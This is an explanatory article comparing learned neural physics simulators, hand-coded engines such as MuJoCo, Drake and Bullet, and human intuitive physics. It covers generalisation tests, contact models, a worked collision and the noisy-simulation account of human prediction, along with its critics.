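# Learned physics engines, hand-coded simulators and human intuitive physics: how to judge whether they generalise alike

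## What is being compared, and what would count as generalising like a person

A physics engine is a computer program that predicts how objects will move. Programmers write the rules of most engines by hand, for video games, films and robotics. Researchers have also trained neural networks to learn such rules from examples of motion, an idea from the 1990s that took roughly its present form in 2016. People make the same kind of prediction in everyday life without being taught, and psychologists call this ability intuitive physics. Researchers often report that a trained network can handle numbers or arrangements of objects that were not in its training data, and some add that people can do the same. These claims are hard to judge, mostly because "generalise" covers several different achievements.

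Someone who has judged from pictures whether four-block towers will stand can do the same for towers of three or five blocks without further practice. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) gave this task to people and to image networks they had trained on 200,000 pictures of four-block towers. The networks outscored people on four-block towers but performed at chance on three-block towers, which people find easier. Whether the networks count as good at predicting towers depends on whether the test includes tower sizes they weren't trained on.

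### States, rollouts and two ways of getting the rules

The state of a scene is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. In *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics*, Chang, Ullman and colleagues (2016) worked with balls in a flat box. Their state vector lists each ball's position, velocity, orientation, spin, mass, type and size, as well as forces such as gravity and friction.

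A simulator is a rule that turns one state into the state a fraction of a second later. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) writes the rule as a function *s*. From a true starting state X₀ it gives X₁ = *s*(X₀), then X₂ = *s*(X₁), and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Errors can accumulate because each predicted state is the input for the next step. A network trained only on true states soon receives slightly wrong ones, unlike anything in its training, and its next prediction may be worse again. In the paper's three-dimensional water scenes, the mean squared error over an 800-step rollout was about a million times the error over a single step, or roughly a thousand times in distance, even though the network was successful. One-step error alone is therefore weak evidence about long predictions.

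Both kinds of engine compute *s*. In a hand-coded simulator, such as MuJoCo, Bullet or the Open Dynamics Engine, people wrote the rules of motion and contact. In a learned simulator, *s* contains many parameters, which training adjusts until the predicted next state matches the recorded one. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) described their learned simulator as "the first general-purpose, learnable physics engine" in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*. The recorded examples usually come from a hand-coded simulator, as in all three of these projects, and an "accurate" prediction is then one that is close to that simulator's output.

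A pixel-based model receives only images or video and has to extract what it needs from them, without being given positions and masses. In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, for example, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) trained a network on pictures of towers. Such a model can go from picture to verdict ("falls", "stands") in one pass, without producing a rollout. Its mistakes are harder to interpret because it may have misread the picture or mispredicted the motion, whereas a learned simulator that receives exact states can only mispredict the motion. People also start from what they see, so comparing a person with a network that receives exact coordinates favours the network.

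Researchers use training data to set a model's parameters, and hold back test data to check whether what it learned carries over to new examples. For a typical material, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used 1,000 simulated trajectories for training, 100 for checks along the way and 100 for the test. Holding data back guards against plain memorising, but the test scenes are normally still similar in kind to the training scenes, because both come from the same generator with the same settings.

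### What can be new about a scene

New starting positions are the mildest form of novelty. The objects, their number and the rules stay the same, and the new positions fall within the range covered in training. Nearly every published accuracy figure comes from tests with at least this much novelty.

Changing the number of objects is a harder test. Battaglia and colleagues trained on systems of six bodies that attract one another by gravity and tested on systems of three and twelve. Chang and colleagues trained on worlds of three, four and five balls and tested on worlds of six, seven and eight. A decade later Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *RiCo*, trained a simulator on scenes of three to ten objects and ran it on scenes of 270.

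A scene that is new to the experimenter may contain little that is new to the network. The network of Chang and colleagues predicts one ball at a time and uses only the neighbours within a short distance, so a ball in a box of eight may have no more neighbours than it would in a box of five. Chang and colleagues say that their design works by making the test data resemble the training data. This is a good way to generalise, and they suggest that people do something similar when they treat a table with eight balls as a familiar scene with more balls. Because of this resemblance, the jump from 10 objects to 270 does not by itself measure how far a network has gone beyond its experience.

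Relations and layouts can change while the number of objects stays the same. Battaglia and colleagues simulated strings as chains of small masses joined by springs. They trained only on strings with one end fixed, and also tested on strings with both ends fixed or neither. Chang and colleagues trained on plain rectangular and L-shaped rooms and tested on rooms with a wall jutting inwards or freestanding obstacles in the middle.

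How well a network handles new shapes depends on which shapes it was trained and tested on. Ouyang and colleagues found that a network trained on varied shapes predicted the motion of spheres even better than one trained on spheres, while a network trained on spheres alone did markedly worse on the varied shapes. "Generalises to new shapes" would be a fair description of only the first result.

Testing on a new kind of event is a larger step again. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) contains eight types of scene, including dominoes, rolling objects and draped cloth. Bear, Wang and colleagues trained models on one type, tested them on the others, and concluded that experience of any single type was not enough to learn a good predictor. The terms used in papers don't reliably indicate how large the step is. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) uses "broad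 generalization" for training on some task templates within a scenario, such as rolling, and testing on the remaining templates of the same scenario, which by the standard of *Physion* is a test within one type of event.

The last case is a new physical law, such as a force that was absent before or friction that vanishes without notice. It matters whether the model receives the change as an input. Battaglia and colleagues varied the strength of gravity in their string scenes, but they supplied its value each time, so the network only had to use a familiar input. When a change is unannounced, no predictor, human or otherwise, could get the first attempt right except by luck, but researchers can measure how it recovers. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) did this in *NovPhy* with a version of the game Angry Birds, giving each player a run of normal tasks and then a run of altered ones. People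 adapted faster than the artificial players. Adapting after further experience is a different ability from being right without any, so a result about one should not be treated as a result about the other. A hand-coded simulator does neither because, as Chang and colleagues point out, someone has to change the code to handle a situation outside its vocabulary.

Gamage and colleagues use a longer list, which also covers new agents, actions and goals. These matter more for a player who acts than for a predictor that only watches. Changes in appearance are another kind of novelty, which affects models that work from pixels but not simulators that work from states. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) reports on models trained with computer-drawn block towers and tested on photographs of real ones. Some of the skill carried over, but every model stayed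 below the human average, even though the physics is the same in both kinds of image.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Writers on this subject make four claims that are easy to run together:

1. The model is accurate.
2. It stays accurate on new scenes.
3. It succeeds and fails on the same scenes as people.
4. It represents the scene as people do.

Each requires more evidence than the one before, and a writer can slip from one to another within a sentence. After comparing their network with a hand-coded simulator, Chang and colleagues add that the network's rollouts preserve dynamics "that may roughly be consistent with people's intuitive expectations". That may well be true, but the comparison with a simulator is not evidence for or against it.

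**Accuracy** is judged by comparing predictions with outcomes on held-back scenes, and with the score that guessing would get. A convincing description of a scene is not enough. Ferrara (2026), in *DominoBench*, gave 30 models that read images a still picture of a chain reaction and asked who in the scene would be hit. The pictures came in pairs that differ in one small measurement, just enough to change whether one person is hit, so any answer that ignores the difference scores 50% on that person. Without help, the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reached at most 75%, though they described the scenes fluently. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates barely helped, which suggests that misreading the picture was not the main problem. When Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation with the quantities it needs, the same models scored between 80% and 92%.

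It also matters whether the true outcome comes from a simulator or from real objects, because matching a simulator doesn't establish that a model matches the real world. Ouyang and colleagues compared their network and a hand-coded engine with camera recordings of real billiard balls, and both were off by more than 18 centimetres after 100 frames, though errors in locating the balls on camera probably account for a good part of that.

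**Accuracy on new scenes.** A claim that a model predicts new scenes accurately means little unless it is clear how those scenes are new. Readers also need to know whether the training data lacked anything similar, whether anyone retrained the model before the test, and how its score compares with its score on familiar scenes. All this is easy to establish for a small network trained on four-block towers, but not for a large model trained on much of the internet, because its training data may have included the test items or close variants of them. Ferrara addresses this by releasing the program that generates the scenes, so that anyone can produce new ones.

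Judging whether a model succeeds and fails on the same scenes as people requires human answers to every scene, as well as the true outcomes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, show that a model can be about as accurate as people on average but give different answers on many scenes. They used 1,200 short videos from *Physion*, each with answers from about 100 people on whether two objects would touch. Classifiers trained on the output of a video network, V-JEPA2, were right 73.2% of the time, and people were right 74.2% of the time. Yet the classifiers' majority answer differed from the people's on 26.4% of the videos. When Li and colleagues split the people into two random halves, the halves differed on only 4.8%.

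The first figure has to be read against the second, because people disagree among themselves and no model can be expected to match them more closely than they match one another. This limit is known as the noise ceiling. Some agreement also arises by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the formula for two judges who are right with probabilities *p* and *q* and whose errors are independent: they will be right together or wrong together on a share *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the trials. If both are right 90% of the time, that share is 82%, so 82% agreement between them would not be evidence that they judge alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce.

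A flawless predictor would fully satisfy the first two claims but fail the claim of human-like errors, because people make errors and it would not. In the tower experiment, people did worse as the towers grew taller, so a model that generalised as they do would have to get worse too.

Even perfect agreement between a model's errors and people's would not show that they use **the same representation**. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting procedures that always return the same list but reach it by different steps. They describe similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Different errors are therefore better evidence of different strategies than similar errors are of similar ones. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) concludes from the tower experiment that the networks'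 physical understanding is dissimilar to that of humans. The different pattern of errors supports this, though part of the difference could come from how the networks process the picture.

Evidence for a shared representation has to come partly from inside the network. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's internal activity while the network stays frozen. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (2026) applied probes to a version of V-JEPA2 and could tell physically possible events from impossible ones about 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It rightly treats whether the network's own predictions reflect the violation as a separate question, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. A stronger test would alter the internal quantity and check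 that the prediction changes to match.

The human side of the comparison is no better understood. In *Mind Games*, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) argue that people predict by running something like a video-game engine in the head (the intuitive physics engine hypothesis). They also say it is an open question how far, and in which situations, people do this. So anyone who claims that a network represents a scene as people do is comparing it with a hypothesis about people.

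### Who needs which claim

Engineers want learned simulators to avoid the problems of hand-coded ones. According to Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, a hand-coded simulator can take years to build and a great deal of computing to run, and even the best are often inaccurate because nobody knows the underlying physics or its parameters well enough. For this purpose only the first two claims matter, and they should be tested on the kinds of new scenes in which the simulator will have to work. Likeness to people adds nothing and could do harm. For example, people tend to see a carefully balanced stack as about to fall, and a simulator for a warehouse robot should not repeat that error.

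Cognitive scientists want a model of the mind, so the illusion is part of what they need to explain. Ullman and colleagues are interested in game engines because these programs take shortcuts, since they need only look right, on a human scale, for a second or two. A network that judges towers better than people do is, to that extent, a worse model of the mind. Some AI researchers want a machine that both predicts reliably and has human-like common sense. They need evidence for all three claims, and high scores on new scenes do not provide it for the third.

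## How a hand-coded simulator works and what it has to be told

A hand-coded simulator can run a scene of three balls or three hundred with the same code. A learned simulator has to acquire this ability from examples, so it is natural to judge it against hand-coded engines. But an engine that can run any scene may still predict the outcome wrongly, and how it works explains where the errors come from.

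### One time step

The engine moves the scene forward in short steps, often of about a thousandth of a second. In each step, it first adds up the non-contact forces on each object, such as those from gravity, springs and motors. It divides the total by the object's mass to get its acceleration, then computes the velocity the object would have at the end of the step if nothing were in its way. Over a millisecond, gravity adds about 0.01 m/s to the speed of a falling ball.

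The engine also has to find which objects touch. Among *n* objects there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for 10 objects and 36,315 for 270. Testing every pair in detail would take too long, so a quick first pass, the broad phase, discards pairs that are clearly apart. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for the MuJoCo engine describes a version of sweep and prune. The engine works out where each object begins and ends along a line through the scene, sorts the objects by position, and keeps only the pairs whose stretches of the line overlap. It then removes more pairs by comparing simple boxes or spheres around the objects.

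The narrow phase tests the remaining pairs with exact geometry. For each contact it returns a point, the direction perpendicular to the touching surfaces, and the distance between them, which is negative if the objects overlap. The geometry is exact only for the shapes the engine uses, and MuJoCo normally replaces an irregular mesh with its convex hull, the shape a tight wrapping would give it. A bowl entered as a single mesh therefore has no hollow, and a marble dropped onto it rests on top, level with the rim. To make a bowl that holds marbles, the user has to build it from several convex pieces.

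The simulator then works out the contact forces. Solid objects may not pass through each other, and a contact can push but not pull. Friction can be at most the pressing force times the coefficient of friction, and it acts against any sliding. These rules are easy to write down but hard to solve, because whether a contact sticks, slides or separates depends on the velocities at the end of the step, and those depend on the contact forces. In a stack, the force at each contact also depends on the forces at all the others.

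Once it has the contact forces, the engine corrects the velocities and moves each object by its new velocity times the length of the time step. That gives the next state, and the loop repeats. The order varies slightly between engines. MuJoCo, for example, detects contacts before it computes gravity, which makes no difference because contacts depend only on the objects' positions.

An engine that checks for contact once per step usually finds a collision only after the objects overlap, and then has to push them apart. With a step of a hundredth of a second, a ball moving at 10 m/s travels 10 cm between checks and could jump straight through a thin wall. Some engines avoid this by tracing each object's path ahead to the moment of impact. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues explain in *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) that most robotics engines don't, because predicting every collision is impractical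 in a complicated scene.

### A collision worked by hand

For two balls that meet head-on, the contact rule is short enough to work through on paper. A 1 kg ball moving at 2 m/s hits a 3 kg ball at rest. The calculation also needs the coefficient of restitution, *e*, which is the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they approached. Here *e* is 0.5. Two equations then fix the velocities after the collision, *v*₁ for the light ball and *v*₂ for the heavy one:

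Momentum: 1 × *v*₁ + 3 × *v*₂ = 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2

Relative speed: *v*₂ − *v*₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1

Adding the two equations gives 4*v*₂ = 3, so *v*₂ = 0.75 m/s and *v*₁ = −0.25 m/s. The light ball bounces back and the heavy one moves forwards. Total momentum is −0.25 + 2.25 = 2, the same as before, and the balls separate at 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 m/s, half their approach speed. Kinetic energy falls from 2 joules to 0.875, because a restitution below 1 means some of it goes into heat, sound and denting the balls.

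A program can get the same result from the impulse, the total push that each ball receives:

*j* = (1 + *e*) × approach speed × *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) = 1.5 × 2 × 0.75 = 2.25

The engine subtracts *j*/*m*₁ from the first ball's velocity and adds *j*/*m*₂ to the second's. The formula contains two masses, one approach speed and one restitution, but not the number of balls in the scene. If another 3 kg ball is at rest further along the line, the engine applies the formula again when the moving heavy ball reaches it, and the two leave at 0.1875 and 0.5625 m/s. With 300 balls, the engine applies the same formula to more contacts.

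A collision rule for pairs can be applied to any number of balls, but when several contacts happen at once, a programmer still has to decide how to combine the pairs. Suppose a ball moving at 1 m/s hits the first of two resting balls that touch each other, and all three are identical and lose no energy. If the engine handles the contacts one after the other, the last ball leaves at 1 m/s and the other two stop, roughly as in a Newton's cradle. If it solves both contacts together, the first ball bounces back at 1/3 m/s and the other two move off together at 2/3 m/s. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy.

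### Three ways to approximate contact

Restitution describes a brief collision. Blocks that rest in a stack or slide across a table stay in contact for many steps, and engines differ most in how they handle this longer contact. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) chose Drake (an open-source robotics toolkit), MuJoCo and Bullet to represent different approaches. Each engine makes a compromise so that the contact rules are easier to solve.

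Drake, in the version Acosta and colleagues tested, treats a contact as a spring with a damper. Drake's *Compliant Point Contact* gives the pressing force as *f* = *kx*(1 + *dẋ*), where *x* is the depth of the overlap, *ẋ* is how fast it is growing, *k* is the stiffness and *d* the dissipation. If the formula gives a negative force, the engine uses zero. Unlike the rigid rules, this gives one definite force for each depth and speed of overlap. The forces and the velocities at the end of the step still depend on each other, so Drake's solver repeats its calculation within each step until they agree. Objects also have to sink into each other before they push back. Acosta and colleagues found that a stiffness of 10,800 newtons per metre best suited their 0.37 kg acrylic cube. At that stiffness, the cube would sink about a third of a millimetre when balanced on a single contact point.

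Stiffer springs reduce the sinking, but the force then changes so abruptly that the engine generally needs shorter steps. Users therefore make hard objects softer in the simulation than they really are. Steel has a stiffness of about 200 billion pascals, but Drake's developers see no practical reason to go above about 10 million in its more detailed contact model, which spreads the pressure over a surface.

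Drake also smooths friction, so that it grows from zero as an object starts to slide. A block on a slope gets no friction until it moves, so it creeps downhill when a real block would stay still. The spring acts at a single point, which works for a ball but poorly for a box lying flat on a table. Modellers usually fix this by putting small spheres at the box's corners. Drake has changed since the comparison. According to Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation*, its developers now prefer a solver that, like MuJoCo's, treats contact as a convex problem.

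MuJoCo computes the accelerations that are closest to those the objects would have without contact, with a penalty for breaking the contact rules. The problem is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point that standard methods can find quickly. To make it convex, MuJoCo's designers dropped the strict rule that surfaces moving apart exert no force on each other. They also softened ("regularised") every contact. The acceleration at a contact is roughly a mixture, *d* × *a*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *a*₀, where *a*₁ is the acceleration that would correct the overlap and *a*₀ is the one without contact. The weight *d* (unrelated to Drake's dissipation) is always below 1, so no contact is perfectly hard.

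As artefacts of the simulation, objects that should stick can slip slowly, and sliding objects can hover. For convex models without the added softness, Le Lidec and colleagues give the gap beneath a hovering object as the time step times the coefficient of friction times the sliding speed. With a time step of a millisecond, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap is half a millimetre. When they used such a model to simulate a cube sliding on a plane, the cube started to bounce.

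MuJoCo's developers reply that all real materials deform a little. A block pushed across a soft surface does rise slightly as it starts to slide, so some of the supposed error is realistic. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo sets the softness for numerical convenience rather than for a physical reason. The developers' reply is a good argument for some softness, but it justifies a particular amount only if the user has fitted that amount to the material.

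Bullet treats contacts as rigid and sets up a complementarity problem, in which either the contact force or the separation speed must be zero at each contact. Its solver adjusts the force at one contact at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle until the forces settle or it reaches a set number of rounds. If it reaches that limit first, it uses the forces it has so far, and a spring-and-damper correction counteracts the remaining overlap.

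Solving contacts one at a time works badly when they depend strongly on one another. Le Lidec and colleagues wrote their own versions of the main solvers and used them to simulate a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1 gram cube. The methods that solve one contact at a time reached their limit on rounds before finding a good solution and produced unrealistic motion, while methods that solve all the contacts together handled the case. This is an extreme case, but it shows that an engine can fail on a new arrangement of objects even when its rules cover everything in the scene.

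Solvers of this family often distort friction too. The maximum friction should be the same in every direction, which makes the limit a circle, but these solvers replace the circle with a square because it is easier to compute with. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues write out, friction can be √2 (about 1.4) times as strong along the diagonals as along the axes. In their simulation, this pushed a cube sideways when it should have slid in a straight line.

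### What the engine needs as input

Before the simulation starts, someone has to supply each object's shape, mass and mass distribution, the friction and bounciness of the surfaces, and the starting positions, orientations and velocities. The engine also needs the strength of gravity, the length of the time step and the solver settings.

The right values for some of these inputs depend on the engine as well as the objects. Drake's contact law uses a dissipation *d* instead of a coefficient of restitution, and the rebound speed can't exceed 1/*d*. With a typical value of 20 seconds per metre, the two balls in the worked example would separate at no more than 0.05 m/s, when they should separate at 1 m/s. When Acosta and colleagues fitted the three engines to recordings of the acrylic cube, the best friction coefficients were 0.10 for Drake, 0.22 for MuJoCo and 0.36 for Bullet, although a tilt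 test on the real cube gave 0.18. They suggest that each engine may need a different value to make up for effects that its contact model leaves out.

Wrong inputs usually produce no warning. If someone enters the heavy ball's mass as 1 kg, the engine sends the light ball forwards at 0.5 m/s when it should bounce back at 0.25 m/s. The result still conserves momentum for the masses entered. With the correct masses, entering a restitution of 0 makes both balls move off together at 0.5 m/s, and entering 1 sends them in opposite directions at 1 m/s each.

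Errors in shape can be just as serious. Ullman and colleagues discuss the roly-poly, a toy with a weighted base that stands up again when someone knocks it over. An engine with the correct shape and weights reproduces this behaviour. If the engine replaces the toy with a simple outline of uniform density, the centre of mass is too high and the toy stays down.

The starting state matters more in longer rollouts. MuJoCo's manual warns that even tiny numerical differences between two states become significant over time, especially in systems with contact. Real collisions amplify small differences in the same way. The same starting state can even give different rollouts in two versions of MuJoCo. So if a learned simulator diverges after many collisions from the hand-coded one it was trained on, that alone doesn't show that it learned the wrong rules.

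Other failures come from rules that are missing or switched off. In MuJoCo, a ball on a level floor can roll indefinitely unless the user turns on rolling friction. The manual also describes pushing a finger into a soft material, pulling it back faster than the material recovers, and pushing again. The second push should feel different, but MuJoCo assumes that every object regains its shape before the next contact. Similarly, an engine with no rule for glue will let two glued blocks separate as if they were unglued. MuJoCo resets the scene with a warning when it finds impossibly large numbers, but a missing rule rarely produces them.

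### New arrangements and the real world

A hand-coded engine can simulate any number or arrangement of objects without new code because its collision formula refers to two objects and their properties, so it applies to any pair. This doesn't make the formula accurate for real objects. If a restitution of 0.5 is wrong for a certain kind of ball, the error recurs at every collision between those balls, however many there are and however they are arranged.

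Shorter time steps and better solvers bring the rollout closer to what the engine's equations imply, but those equations may still describe the real objects badly. Acosta and colleagues ran their cube simulations at 1,480 steps per second and found that shorter steps did not improve any engine's predictions. The remaining error had to come from elsewhere, such as the contact models, the inputs or the recordings.

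Written rules are useful partly because people can inspect them. When a simulated cube veers off course, a programmer can trace the fault to the square friction limit and replace that limit. A network trained on the engine's output would learn to make cubes veer too, but it would have no separate friction rule to replace.

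## Using a noisy simulator as a model of human prediction

A hand-coded simulator that starts from one exact state returns one outcome, such as a tower falling. People give graded answers, vary from one occasion to the next, and make some mistakes much more often than others. The intuitive physics engine (IPE) is an attempt to explain these patterns by running an ordinary simulator on uncertain information about the scene. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) introduced the model and tested it in five experiments. Kenneth Craik had already proposed in 1943 that the brain holds working models of the world and runs them to see what would happen, much as an engineer tests a bridge design before building it.

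### From one rollout to a graded judgement

The model starts from a three-dimensional description of the scene, with the position, shape and mass of every block. A person can only estimate these from what they see, so the model shifts each block by a small random amount. The parameter σ sets the typical size of the shift. The model can also add a small random push, with a typical size φ, to represent a draught or a knock that the person can't rule out. A third parameter, μ, sets how much heavier the person thinks the heavy blocks are than the light ones.

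The Open Dynamics Engine then runs the altered scene forward like any other. The model repeats the procedure with new random shifts and pushes. It estimates the probability of an event as the share of runs in which the event happens, so if a ball lands in a hole in 7 runs out of 10, the estimate is 70%. For falling towers, Battaglia and colleagues used a finer measure, the average proportion of blocks that fell. The model can also use the same runs to predict other things, such as which way the tower will fall.

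Battaglia and colleagues gave the model the objects' true positions with added noise instead of modelling vision, so it is a hypothesis about what people do once they have a rough idea of the scene.

### The tower experiments

In the first experiment, 13 people rated whether 60 towers of ten blocks would fall, on a scale from 1 to 7, and saw each tower six times. The towers were hard to judge, and only 66% of the ratings were right when Battaglia and colleagues converted them to yes or no. The noisy simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same simulator without noise is right about every tower by definition, but its predictions matched people's ratings less closely, with a correlation of 0.64.

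One tower stood in the exact simulation but was so delicately balanced that nearly all slightly altered versions of it fell. People rated it among the least stable in the set, as the noisy model predicted.

Participants saw the true outcome after each answer, but they do not seem to have learned the task from this feedback. Their answers did not improve with practice, and the average ratings of ten new people who got no feedback had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the original group. This correlation also roughly indicates the noise ceiling. The model matched the original group's ratings almost as well as the new group did.

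Battaglia and colleagues had chosen the two noise levels that best fitted these ratings. Position errors were a fifth of a block's shorter side, and pushes were about as strong as a light tap. Because they could adjust both settings to get a good fit, these ratings are weaker evidence for the model than the later experiments, which kept the same position noise and changed the question or the scene. The figures below are correlations between the model's predictions and people's average judgements.

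| Question | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores mass) |
| Which way, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores mass) |
| Which colour of block falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
| The same, with the direction of the bump shown | 0.86 | 0.64 (ignores obstacles) |

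In the experiments with heavy blocks, towers came in pairs with the same shape but with the weight in different places. A model that used only the shape would have to give the same answer for both. People's answers differed between the two towers in much the same way as the noisy simulator's.

The bumped-table experiment tests generalisation most directly of these tests. Ten people saw red and yellow blocks on a table and judged which colour would be more likely to fall off if something knocked the table. Battaglia and colleagues combined 12 arrangements of blocks, which varied in number, shape and stacking, with five tables, four of which had obstacles fixed to their edges. People had only ten easy practice trials and occasional feedback. The model needed no training for the new scenes, because its engine applies the same rules to any arrangement. However, the researchers made its simulated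 push stronger to match the bumps that people had seen in practice.

They also tried to predict people's answers without any physics, using visible features of the scene such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. This did worse than the simulator in every experiment. The result is evidence against the features they tried, but a network that learns its own features from images might do better. Researchers have since compared the IPE with such networks and tested it on seven kinds of event.

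### Why noise makes stable towers look unstable

Noise in the observed positions makes stable towers look unstable more often than it makes unstable towers look stable, even though it is as likely to make a block look better supported as worse supported. The following small calculation illustrates why, using invented numbers rather than results from the experiments.

Suppose a tower has four blocks, each 1 m wide, and that its three joints are independent. Suppose also that each joint holds if the upper block's centre is less than 0.5 m to the side of the lower block's. If an observer typically misjudges each block's position by 0.1 m, the error in the offset they see has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 m.

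Suppose all three offsets are really 0.4 m, so the tower is stable. Each joint is 0.1 m inside the limit, or 0.71 standard deviations, and a normal distribution gives it a 76% chance of looking sound. The tower looks stable only if all three joints do:

0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.44

So the stable tower seems to fall about 56% of the time.

Now move one block so that its offset is 0.6 m, and leave the other two offsets at 0.4 m. This tower falls. To look stable, the bad joint has to appear sound, which has a chance of 24%, and so do both good ones:

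0.24 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.14

The unstable tower seems to stand about 14% of the time. In both towers every joint is 0.1 m from the limit, and the errors are symmetrical. The difference arises because a tower needs every joint to hold in order to stand, but only one has to fail for it to fall. The imbalance grows with the number of joints:

| Joints | Stable tower seems to fall | Unstable tower seems to stand |
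|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 56% | 14% |
| 9 | 92% | 3% |

More noise also increases the bias. If the observer misjudges each block by 0.2 m, the model's setting for a block of this width, the stable three-joint tower seems to fall 74% of the time and the unstable one seems to stand 15% of the time.

The effect depends on how precarious the tower is. With all three offsets at 0.1 m and the original noise, the tower would seem to fall less than 1% of the time. Battaglia and colleagues point out that delicately balanced arrangements may be rare in everyday life, so a bias against them would cause people few errors. In a real tower, the joints aren't independent, because moving one block changes the joints above and below it, and each joint has to support everything above it. The full model accounts for this because it simulates the whole tower.

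The model's answers also vary more from one occasion to the next when each is an average over a few runs rather than hundreds. Battaglia and colleagues compared the variation in people's answers with the variation in the model's, and estimated that people use roughly three to seven runs per judgement. With five runs of the stable tower in the illustration, the share in which it falls would typically differ from 56% by about 22 percentage points. A person who predicts this way would often contradict their own earlier answer, even though their beliefs about physics had not changed.

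### Problems that people solve without simulating

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus have argued for years that this account claims too much. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), they and their colleagues call it too weak, because people draw conclusions that a simulation could reach only with great effort or not at all, and too strong, because it predicts good answers where people give bad ones.

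Sealed containers are their clearest example of the weakness. Someone who shakes a closed box full of objects knows that the objects are still inside. To simulate this, an engine has to compute every collision, and the work grows with each object added. The rule that things stay in a closed container gives the answer at once. Sometimes there isn't enough information to run a simulation. If an airline loses a locked suitcase on its way to Chicago and it turns up three days later in Dallas, the owner can be sure that a shirt packed in it is still there without knowing what happened to the suitcase on the way.

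An experiment by Kevin Smith and colleagues, which Davis and colleagues describe, shows people taking this kind of shortcut. Participants watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation fitted most of their answers. But when the ball had to pass through one target to reach the other, people gave the right answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

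People's errors are evidence that the account is too strong. When people are asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after the string is cut, many draw the wrong general shape. They are much more accurate when asked to place a bucket to catch the weight. The physics is the same in both tasks, so one simulator with one level of noise shouldn't give such different answers. People also make systematic errors about balance beams, and Davis and colleagues report that errors in perceiving the positions can't explain these mistakes. They note that a balance beam is a kind of block tower, which could turn up among the random towers of the 2013 experiments. Gyroscopes pose a similar problem, because the Open Dynamics Engine can simulate them but most people find their behaviour hard to believe.

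Davis and colleagues accept that people sometimes simulate, and most of this is consistent with that. One of their own examples is good evidence for it. Daniel Schwartz asked people which of two equally tall and equally full glasses, one wide and one narrow, they would have to tilt further before the water poured out. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

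Supporters of the IPE also accept that it has limits. Ullman and colleagues agree that people solve some problems by quick qualitative reasoning and find wheels and other spinning objects hard to simulate. They add that some errors in early studies went away when researchers used more realistic displays. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) also starts from the finding that simulation doesn't fully explain people's behaviour in some demanding or unfamiliar conditions.

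Researchers still disagree about when people simulate. Davis and colleagues complain that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone specifies this. Without such a rule, a researcher can count a good fit as evidence of simulation and attribute a bad fit to people using some other method. Davis and colleagues also object to the choice of experiments. Battaglia and colleagues introduce their subject with stacks of dishes, overloaded branches and badly packed grocery bags, but they tested rectangular blocks, which a physics engine handles easily.

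People's ability to handle new scenes also does not show that they predict by simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that reasoning by rules could be about as general as simulation, provided the rules cover physical behaviour that occurs in many situations. The rule about closed containers, for example, works for any number of objects.

### Judgements that no count of simulations can produce

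Some errors should be impossible even for a noisy simulation. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) looked for three of them: losing track of objects, getting the order of events wrong, and giving probabilities that contradict one another.

To test for lost objects, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed 100 people a tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers. One picture showed the real result, and the others had a missing block, an extra block, or blocks of the wrong colour or shape. People chose correctly on an average of 6.33 of 14 trials, while guessing would give 3.5 on average. They did no better than guessing when the wrong pictures had an extra block. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues argue that a simulation has to keep every block, because a missing one would change how the others fall.

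This result is weaker evidence against simulation than it may seem. The standing tower stayed on the screen, so people could have counted its blocks and compared them with each pile, without imagining any motion. Their poor performance suggests that they didn't check individual blocks carefully, or couldn't in a jumbled pile. Someone could imagine a tower's collapse well enough to say that it falls to the left without being able to list the blocks at the end. Still, anyone who holds that people simulate all ten blocks has to explain why people can't report what happened to those blocks.

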